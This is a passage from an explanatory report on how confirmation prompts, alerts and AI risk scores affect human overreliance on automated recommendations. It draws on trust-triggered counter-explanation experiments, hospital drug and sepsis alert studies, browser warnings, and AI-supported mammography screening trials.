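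The pause reduced overreliance and improved accuracy when trust was high, while the "thinking" message did little. But the evidence is weak. The researchers report the pause results only in a chart, without a significance test. No group had a pause on every question, so the experiment cannot show whether pausing people only when their trust was high worked better than pausing them every time.

A related experiment compared triggered and constant use of *counter-explanations*, short texts giving reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. Showing one only when trust was above 8 reduced overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and the AI. Accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. Showing one on every question helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people whose trust was high did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none.

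That pattern suggests that people pay more attention to an intervention when they see it only occasionally. But Srinivasan and Thomason did not test whether the difference between triggered and constant counter-explanations could be due to chance. The groups also had only 30 people each for the science questions and 20 each for the diagnoses.

The analysis of high-trust moments is also not a fully randomised comparison, because a counter-explanation can change how much someone trusts the AI on the next question. People who still report high trust after seeing several counter-explanations may be unusually trusting compared with high-trust people in the control group. Very trusting people also contribute more of these moments. Averaging each person's results first would correct for that, but most groups had fewer than 10 people with enough relevant cases.

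In another experiment, the researchers replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave supporting explanations when participants' trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high. Overreliance at high trust was 42.4%, compared with 56.4% in a group that received no explanations, and underreliance at low trust was 44.4%, compared with 65.1%. So the approach does not seem to depend on a simulated AI, though this test again had only 30 people in each group.

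A hospital would struggle to use this trigger because it would have to ask doctors about their trust after every dose or infer it from their behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier answers and outcomes, and none had an F1 score above 0.5 for identifying moments of high or low trust. F1 combines the share of such moments that a method finds with the share of its detections that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas a doctor may not find out for days, if at all, whether a dose was right.

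### Trust and confidence can select opposite cases

Trust is a state of the person, while a confidence score describes a recommendation. Suppose a doctor rates her trust in the software at 9, and it recommends a dose with a confidence of 0.95. A trust trigger set at 8 would make her pause, but the hospital's confidence threshold of 0.80 would not. If a colleague rates his trust at 4 and the software recommends a dose with a confidence of 0.72, only the confidence threshold would make him pause.

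A prompt can prevent an error only if the recommendation is wrong and the person would otherwise accept it. Each trigger measures part of this risk. The table below combines the chance of a wrong recommendation with the chance of accepting it for 1,000 recommendations of each kind, assuming calibrated confidence scores and the acceptance rates for wrong diagnoses that Srinivasan and Thomason reported (26% at high trust and 8% otherwise).

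| Confidence | Wrong recommendations | Accepted at high trust | Accepted at lower trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 280 | 73 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 13 | 4 |

Without prompts, people would accept 112 wrong recommendations out of 4,000. The confidence trigger would prompt people on 95 of these and the trust trigger on 86, each using 2,000 prompts. Prompting only when confidence is low and trust is high would cover 73 with 1,000 prompts. If the hospital must limit interruptions, combining the two measures is more efficient than using either alone.

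In the example, the confidence threshold never flags the 17 errors with a score of 0.95, even though 13 of them reach someone inclined to believe the software. The trust trigger covers those 13, but it also interrupts 950 correct recommendations.

These numbers are illustrative. The acceptance rates come from cases in which the doctor had first chosen a different diagnosis, and they are assumed to be the same at every displayed confidence level. The earlier logic-puzzle experiment suggests that high confidence makes people more likely to accept wrong answers. If so, doctors would accept more errors at 0.95 than the table shows, and the trust trigger would be more valuable.

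Srinivasan and Thomason note that high trust is less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the person. They suggest that better triggers could use both the user's and the AI's confidence, but their experiments did not test this combination.

### Separating the trigger from the step

Ghosh and colleagues required an exercise on every task, Poonsiriwong and colleagues triggered a step in response to suspected manipulation, and Srinivasan and Thomason triggered one in response to trust. None of the three teams used low AI confidence as the trigger, so their results are indirect evidence about whether a confirmation step works better when a low confidence score triggers it.

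A direct test would compare prompting people on low-confidence recommendations, on the same number of randomly chosen recommendations, and on every recommendation. The earlier example of 1,000 calibrated doses gives the expected results if people read every prompt equally carefully and catch 60% of the errors in the recommendations they are prompted on.

| When the prompt appears | Prompts | Errors among the prompts | Errors stopped |
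|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 0.70 | 100 | 40 | 24 |
| At random | 100 | about 8 | about 5 |
| Every time | 1,000 | 84 | about 50 |

The low-confidence prompts stop about five times as many errors as the random ones, even though the doctor is no more careful with them. This advantage comes entirely from the fact that errors are more common among the software's low-confidence recommendations. To find out whether the trigger also changes the doctor's behaviour, researchers would have to compare catch rates, meaning the share of errors the doctor catches when prompted. A catch rate of 60% for low-confidence prompts and 30% for random ones would suggest that people check more carefully when they have reason to expect an error.

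Even that result could come from either the warning that the dose is doubtful or the requirement to confirm it, since a low-confidence prompt includes both. The experiment could separate these causes by adding a fourth group that sees the words "low confidence" beside the same 100 doses but doesn't have to confirm them. If that group caught as many errors as the group with the prompt, the hospital could keep the label and drop the confirmation.

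The random group would make the experiment long, because observing 100 wrong doses would take about 1,200 prompts in that group, compared with about 250 in the low-confidence group. Researchers could shorten the experiment by planting extra errors, but people who meet many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. In the experiment on AI plans, three of the five plans contained errors, and hardly anyone would keep using dosing software that was wrong that often.

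Experiments that test the timing of prompts need to show each group the same number of them. In the comparison of triggered and constant counter-explanations, people in the constant group saw 30, while those in the triggered group saw them only when their trust was high. The triggered version may have worked better because it appeared at the right moments or because it appeared less often. Showing another group as many counter-explanations as the triggered group saw, but at random moments, would have separated these two possibilities.

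### What one session can show about habit

Each of these experiments lasted an hour or less. People reviewed five AI plans in one, answered 30 questions in another and saw about 13 warnings in the third. A doctor who has to confirm one dose in 10 would see 13 prompts in about 130 orders. The experiments therefore measured how people respond to a step that is still new to them, and that response could weaken after months of use.

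They also reveal little about changes within the session. In the experiments on AI plans and manipulative chatbots, everyone did the tasks in the same order. If people paid less attention near the end, the researchers could not easily have told whether the cause was habituation, tiredness, or errors that were harder to spot.

Participants also had unusual reasons to be careful. Ghosh and colleagues offered a bonus for good feedback, and Srinivasan and Thomason paid 10 cents for each correct final answer. Reporting a problem with an AI plan took little extra work, because everyone had to write feedback even if they had found no error. On a hospital ward, confirming a dose might take one click, while rejecting it means working out another dose and perhaps calling a pharmacist. Unlike these participants, a busy doctor therefore has an incentive to confirm.

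Repetition could also help, because a doctor who has answered the assumptions question many times might start asking it without a prompt. But the doctor might instead learn which answer gets past the screen fastest. To tell which is happening, a hospital would need to follow the same doctors for months, measure how often they catch comparable errors early and late in that period, and sometimes remove the step to see whether they still check.

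## Hospital alerts and browser warnings after thousands of prompts

The experiments on confirmation steps were too short for participants to get used to the steps. Hospitals and browser makers have longer records. Hospitals log how doctors respond to warnings in prescribing software, and browser makers count how often people click past security warnings.

Most of these prompts follow fixed rules and don't depend on an AI's confidence. Prescribing software checks an order against a database and warns the doctor if, for example, the new drug interacts with one the patient already takes. A browser warns when a site is on a list of malicious pages, or when it can't verify the site's security certificate.

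The way people treat a recurring prompt that is usually a false alarm carries over from hospital alerts and browser warnings to AI confirmation steps. The override rates don't, because prompts triggered by a well-chosen confidence threshold would involve an actual error more often.

### What an override rate measures

The *override rate* is the share of warnings that users dismiss to carry on as they intended. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts, in which average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In most of the studies, clinicians also checked patients' records and judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

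| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |

These ranges are rough. For kidney alerts, the review gives 27% as the lowest share of appropriate overrides, but its list of studies includes one with 12%.

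A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. Suppose a rule in a hospital's software produces 1,000 alerts, of which 50 concern a real danger. A doctor who judges every alert correctly overrides 950, or 95%. Another who overrides 950 at random has the same rate but stops, on average, only two or three of the 50 dangers.

Checking whether the overrides were appropriate doesn't distinguish these two doctors well either. About 95% of the random doctor's overrides would be judged appropriate, because 95% of the alerts were false alarms. To estimate a catch rate (the share of justified alerts that the doctor acts on), a hospital also has to count the alerts that doctors accepted.

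Two studies of kidney alerts in the review show that doctors can be right about most of their overrides and still miss most of the justified alerts. In an intensive-care study, doctors overrode 97.1% of the alerts, and 87.5% of those overrides were appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, they wrongly overrode about 12 and accepted about 3, so even if all 3 were justified, they accepted only 19% of the justified alerts. In an outpatient study, doctors overrode 78.2% of the alerts, and only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. They wrongly overrode about 55 of every 100 alerts and accepted about 22, so they accepted at most 28% of the justified ones. Each study used its own criteria, so this comparison can't establish which doctors did better.

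An alert can also be useful even when a doctor overrides it. According to Poly and colleagues, "will monitor" was among the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding. A doctor might order the drug but add a blood test because of the alert, and the log would record only an override.

Many false alarms come from the rules that trigger alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found that most allergy-checking systems rely on rule databases. Some rules warn about a whole class of drugs when the patient reacted to one of them, and allergy lists often mix true allergies with ordinary side effects. Doctors are more likely to accept an alert they rarely see, or one that names the exact drug in the patient's allergy record. In one study of two academic medical centres, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in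 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

There is less evidence on harm. Only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined harm, and the review lists all five as finding more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides. Légat and colleagues found one study that measured outcomes for allergy alerts, in which overridden alerts seldom led to harm. These findings are compatible because an inappropriate override can raise a patient's risk even if most overrides are harmless.

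### Habit or judgement

A doctor may dismiss an alert because it is irrelevant or because dismissing it has become automatic. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, tried to measure the second cause. They analysed 66,049 appearances of one alert, shown to 1,152 physicians at a hospital campus in Singapore over about 20 months.

The alert appeared for patients whose urinary catheter had been in place for a long time, which raises the risk of infection. A physician could order the catheter removed, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert. A dismissed alert came back the next time the physician opened that patient's record. The hospital had built the alert itself, so nobody had seen it before the study began, and the researchers could follow each physician from their first encounter with it. Physicians dismissed 91.2% of the alerts.

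Wang and colleagues gave each physician a *habit strength* between 0 and 1, starting at 0. After each alert, they updated it with the rule

new strength = old strength + α × (action − old strength),

where the action is 1 for a dismissal and 0 for any other response, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, the first dismissal raises habit strength from 0 to 0.1 and the second raises it to 0.19. After ten dismissals in a row it is 0.65, and one proper response then lowers it to 0.59. The researchers repeated the analysis with α at 0.01 and 0.05.

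A one-standard-deviation increase in habit strength was associated with 1.64 to 1.81 times the odds of dismissing the next alert, after adjustment for the physician, patient and setting. From the average dismissal rate of 91.2%, that would be a rise to about 94% or 95%. Based on the published correlations, habit strength accounted for 5% to 18% of the variation in dismissals before adjustment.

Wang and colleagues did not try to estimate what share of dismissals habit caused, and neither figure measures it. They defined habit strength as a weighted average of a physician's past dismissals, and they got similar results with the plain past dismissal rate. A physician with a lasting good reason to dismiss the alert would therefore also score high. For example, a visiting specialist who isn't responsible for the catheter might dismiss the alert every time and be right to leave the decision to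 someone else.

The response times are more suggestive. Physicians dismissed 72.5% of alerts in under three seconds and 13.2% in under one second. The average response took 5.9 seconds at the first encounter and 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth. By then a physician would know the text by heart, so a quick response doesn't prove that the physician ignored the patient. But one second leaves very little time to consider whether the patient still needs a catheter. Interns and senior specialists showed much the same pattern.

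In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that doctors in a Seoul emergency department overrode 63.8% of 102,887 drug alerts. The rate was 57.1% for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least. It was 86.4% for patients with cuts and 49.4% for those with nausea or vomiting. The differences by severity remained after the researchers adjusted for the doctors' rank and specialty and for the type of alert and drug. Purely automatic dismissal should hardly depend on the patient, so the doctors must still have been using some judgement about the patient or the alert, even after repeated exposure.

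Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, followed 993 doctors at the same hospital for 18 months after it introduced new software. The alerts appeared as a line of text under the order, so doctors could ignore them without clicking anything. Doctors overrode 61.9% of the 2.7 million alerts. The override rate began to rise after about a year, and doctors' rates averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. Rates tended to rise more among doctors who received more alerts.

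That is what habituation would look like, and it happened without any pop-ups to dismiss. But Cha and colleagues did not check whether the overrides were appropriate. Some of the increase may come from doctors learning which alerts were useless, and doctors who get more alerts have more chances to learn this.

### Computer warnings in the brain and in the browser

Hospital logs record what doctors did but not whether they looked at the message. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured attention more directly in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). They showed people security warnings repeatedly while tracking their brain activity with an fMRI scanner. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell less when the warning's appearance changed between showings.

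A familiar picture takes less effort to recognise, so weaker brain activity does not necessarily mean a worse decision. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues therefore also studied behaviour in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In the laboratory, they scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installed phone apps, some of which asked for risky permissions. Participants heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

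Wang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for hospitals, in which rare, high-risk alerts would have a different design, but they did not test it. Changing how a prompt looks can't make it right more often. If the invented hospital restyled every prompt each week, its doctors might spend longer looking at false alarms and still learn that they were false.

Browser records show that people heed some warnings they see often. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw during ordinary browsing. The table gives the *click-through rate*, the share of warnings after which people continued to the site.

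| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a site that imitates another to steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

False alarms may explain part of the difference between the rows. A site is usually on a malware list because someone found malware there, whereas many certificate problems come from an honest site owner's mistake, such as letting a certificate expire. People who have clicked past several certificate warnings without harm have correctly learned that these warnings are often false alarms.

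The gap between the browsers must have other causes. Going past a certificate warning took more clicks in Firefox, and Firefox could remember the user's decision, so people saw fewer repeat warnings for the same site. The two browsers may also have different kinds of users. *Experimenting at Scale with Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Reeder and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomised experiment in Chrome on the effect of design. Users clicked through about 68% of Chrome's own certificate warnings and about 56% of those that imitated Firefox's, so copying the design closed about a third of the gap. Adding pictures, such as a policeman, made almost no difference.

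In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues reported that a later redesign persuaded many more people to turn back. They credited visual cues that made the safe choice stand out, but they failed at their other goal of making people understand the warning. A hospital could likewise reduce confirmations by using a bright "Change dose" button and a faint "Confirm" link. If doctors followed the button without understanding the problem, they would stop more wrong doses but also reject more right ones.

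### A warning that a click could not dismiss

A hard stop is more restrictive than a bright button because it blocks the order. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial of such a warning that they and their colleagues published in 2010. The warning was about combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

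The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to an intervention group or a control group. When someone in the intervention group ordered one of the drugs for a patient already taking the other, the software blocked the order. To get the antibiotic anyway, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the patient needed it to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers called the warning a "nearly" hard stop because of that second option, which clinicians used for only seven alerts. For the control group, the hospitals kept their usual practice of having a pharmacist phone the clinician about the risk.

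The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the intervention group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the control group where an alert would have appeared. Few of the prompts discussed in this section had such a large effect, and the control group received a phone call from a pharmacist rather than no intervention.

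The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end. Strom and Schinnar suggest that the alert's effect may have begun to wear off. Clinicians getting used to this alert seems an incomplete explanation, because 55 clinicians received 194 alerts, an average of fewer than four each. They may also have been tired of other alerts or learned from colleagues how to get an order through. With so few alerts, the decline may also be partly due to chance.

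The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial early because the warning had interfered with the treatment of four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that they could trace to these delays. Still, the alerts involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 was affected. Before the trial, the same board had been so sure the warning would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

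Nobody counted how many bleeds the warning prevented, so the trial can't show whether it did more good than harm. In terms of the cost rule, a hard stop can raise the catch rate but also make each wrongful rejection more harmful, because a doctor can't quickly reverse it. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* quotes Strom as saying that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously". His example of a suitable use was isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, prescribed to a pregnant woman. There is almost never a good reason to prescribe it in that case, so a hard stop would rarely block a correct order.

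### A prediction score that triggers the alert

Sepsis alerts work more like a confidence threshold than drug alerts do, because a model's score triggers them. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. An alert appears when the score is high, whereas a confidence threshold prompts a person when the software's confidence in a recommendation is low. But the hospital still has to choose a threshold, which determines how many alerts are false alarms.

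Aquino describes one hospital in the magazine *CAP Today* that set its sepsis alert threshold at 6% in the emergency department and 8% on the wards. A clinician who gets the alert has to open a set of sepsis orders or choose another response, such as "symptoms don't fit" or "treatment has already begun."

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 (7%) of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model would have flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), including only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

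Epic disputed the University of Michigan's study of its sepsis prediction tool, and part of the disagreement was about what counts as predicting sepsis. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained that way learns partly to predict what clinicians have already noticed. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and left out scores generated after a clinician had stepped in.

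About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians would evaluate roughly eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* gives the number as 15, but the published counts support eight. If clinicians re-evaluated patients at every alert to find sepsis that would develop within the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case.

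Even a true alert helps only if the clinician didn't already suspect sepsis. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics in time anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183, or one for every 38 hospitalisations flagged, which would give clinicians a reason to stop reading the alerts.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version outperformed the first at all four, where the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The researchers compared the sites at whatever threshold gave a sensitivity of 60%. The last column below is calculated from the share of true alerts.

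| Health system | Threshold | AUROC | Flagged patients with sepsis | Evaluations per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 8 |
| Oregon Health & Science | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 4 |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 4 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 5 |

The same score meant different things in different places. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to flag 60% of cases, so MetroHealth's setting of 35 would have flagged fewer there. A higher AUROC didn't guarantee more useful alerts either. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a larger share of its alerts were false than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

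The 60% sensitivity also somewhat overstates the model's performance, because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. The software doesn't use its scores for these patients, who made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the sensitivity there was about 42%. That is still better than the 33% in the 2021 study, with about the same share of true alerts, though the two studies defined sepsis differently.

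These figures count each patient once, whereas clinicians may see several alerts about the same patient. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version by patient and by prediction, using its standard form and a threshold of 25, across 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Counting by patient gave 6 false alerts for every true one and an AUROC of 0.86. Judging each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave 24 false alerts for every true one and an AUROC of 0.62.

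Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff, and the 2026 study of four health systems recommends doing so. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think an early false alarm silences the alerts that would have come just before sepsis began. This may overstate the harm, because a clinician who took the first alert seriously would already be watching the patient. But a clinician who dismissed it in two seconds would not be watching and would get no further alerts for eight hours.

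None of these validation studies measured how often clinicians acted on a true alert. The Boston study couldn't, because no clinician saw the software's scores. The studies report how many false alarms a threshold produces, and for sepsis that number remains high even with the better model.

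## Breast screening, where an AI score decides who gets a second look

Breast screening offers evidence on both AI scores and how clinicians use them, because radiologists have used the scores in screening hundreds of thousands of women and researchers have counted the cancers detected.

European screening programmes normally use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (a breast X-ray). In Germany, the two radiologists work independently. If either one sees something suspicious, a group of radiologists meets to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In the Skåne region of Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict.

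A second reading rarely changes the outcome, because most women screened don't have cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is about 2,300 extra readings for each extra cancer found, and many countries are short of the specialists who do them.

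### A threshold for the second reader

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI could choose which mammograms need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading.

In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. Transpara's developers calibrated the score to put about a tenth of mammograms at each level, so a 10 means that a scan looks more suspicious than most others, but it doesn't give the probability of cancer. In the trial, 7.2% of scans scored 10.

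As with the sepsis model, a high score brings more human attention, and a low one is in effect a confident "normal".

Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group.

| Score | Radiologists | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

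Even if the single radiologist had missed half of the cancers in the lowest group, a perfect second reader would have had to read about 5,000 mammograms to find each missed cancer. Reading the same number of mammograms with a score of 10 would find far more of them.

The table includes only cancers that radiologists found, and they may have looked harder at scans that scored 10. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which only 45% of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between screenings after a normal result, had scored 10. More than half fell below the threshold, although some may not have been visible on the mammogram.

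### What happened to the women in MASAI

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the screening results for the whole trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the results for interval cancers, the trial's main outcome.

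| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per woman screened with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

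The result for interval cancers is less decisive. Their rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, but it did not establish a reduction.

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the published rates correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which appear between screenings (about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other). Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm, but all of them count as successes in the sensitivity figure. Reassuringly, low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the least aggressive kind of early cancer, was no more common with AI, with three cases in each group.

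Sixteen radiologists at one hospital unit, most of them very experienced, read all the mammograms. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a larger British trial that will include nearly 700,000 women and test whether most mammograms need only one specialist.

### Radiologists who often overruled the AI

The MASAI researchers wanted the AI to influence the radiologists, who saw the risk score from the start. For scans scored 8 to 10, radiologists could also display marks on suspicious areas, but only after a first look without them. Hernström and colleagues hoped for a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists would miss fewer cancers on high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones.

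Radiologists were also told to recall every woman whose scan was in the top 1% for risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They did not just follow the AI's suggestion, and recalled only 38.9% of these women. In the earlier analysis by Lång and colleagues, they recalled 189 of 490, and 136 of the 189 had cancer.

But this evidence covers only high scores. Overreliance on a wrong low score would mean that a single radiologist cleared a scan showing a cancer because the software had rated it a 3. To measure that, researchers would have to re-examine the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers and compare what radiologists had missed at each score.

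### The German safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. The software, Vara MG, had two thresholds. It tagged the least suspicious mammograms, a little over half, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It selected the most suspicious 1.5% for a *safety net*, a prompt that appeared only after the radiologist had judged the scan normal.

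The radiologist first read a safety-net scan without being told that the AI had flagged it as suspicious. If the radiologist also found it suspicious, no alert appeared. If the radiologist called it normal, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The radiologist could then accept or reject the suggestion.

| Stage | Mammograms |
|---|---|
| Read with AI support | 260,739 |
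| Above the safety-net threshold | 3,959 |
| Prompt shown | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the verdict | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists changed their assessment after 48% of the prompts, and about 1 in 11 prompts led to a cancer diagnosis. Unlike the sepsis alerts, the safety net does not prompt clinicians who have already noticed the problem.

Every scan also had another reader, who might have caught some of the 204 cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues' claim that these would otherwise have been missed is too strong. For more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI software.

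The number of cancers among the women with the 1,156 rejected prompts is also unknown. If 1% of these women had cancer, radiologists acted on about 94% of the cancers for which they saw a prompt, but if 20% did, radiologists acted on less than half. Both figures ignore any cancers that the group meeting dismissed after a radiologist had accepted a prompt. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow these women for two to three years.

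PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and some used it for scans tagged "normal" and switched to other software for the rest. The comparison group therefore had a higher share of suspicious scans. To correct for this, the researchers gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the radiologists involved and the AI's tag.

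| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the apparent benefit and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. It may well be right, since the researchers got similar results with several other methods and found almost no difference when they applied their own method to a placebo intervention. But the size of the benefit depends on this correction much more than MASAI's results depend on any statistical adjustment. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

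The safety-net counts don't require a comparison between the groups. They amount to 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, so the prompt could account for most of the corrected difference of 1.0 per 1,000.

### Why a prompt on disagreement is different

The dosing software could work like the safety net instead of having the doctor confirm its dose. The doctor would enter a dose without seeing the software's, and a prompt would appear only if the two were far apart.

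The doctor makes a first judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion, so a wrong suggestion can't shape it. The prompt also carries more information than a routine request to confirm, because it appears when two judgements conflict and at least one must be wrong. Unlike learning to defer, this approach doesn't require an estimate of how good the doctor is at each kind of case, because the software waits for the doctor's actual answer.

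When a doctor has to confirm the AI's answer, a careless click lets the AI's errors through. In PRAIM, the easiest response was to reject the prompt and keep the original verdict. Radiologists who got used to the prompts would therefore tend to ignore the AI, much as doctors ignore hospital drug alerts. The programme would lose some of the benefit of the prompts but still have its ordinary double reading.

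The 110 radiologists in the AI group had little chance to become habituated to the prompts, since they saw 2,233 in about 20 months, or about one a month each. They spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans with no AI label and 16 seconds on those tagged "normal". Some of the extra time must reflect harder scans, but 99 seconds is still far longer than the one- and two-second dismissals of the catheter alert in Singapore.

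In breast screening, asking radiologists for their own answer before they saw the AI's added no extra step, because reading the scan was already their job. In most other work it would add a step, and an organisation that introduced AI so that people wouldn't have to work out each answer would lose that benefit.

The design also gives no warning when the radiologist and the AI make the same mistake, and PRAIM's version could challenge a radiologist's normal reading but not a false alarm. People who judge first may still defer to the AI afterwards, as Srinivasan and Thomason's doctors did. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI output showed something they had overlooked, but about as often because they trusted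 the AI more than themselves.

Another option is to send the disagreement to someone else. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's results. Any scan with an AI risk score above a set threshold then went to a group discussion, even if no radiologist had flagged it, so nobody had to overturn their own verdict alone. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) similarly used an AI after ordinary double reading to send extra cases for review.

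### Wrong ratings in the laboratory

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues got a much more worrying result. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and were told it came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

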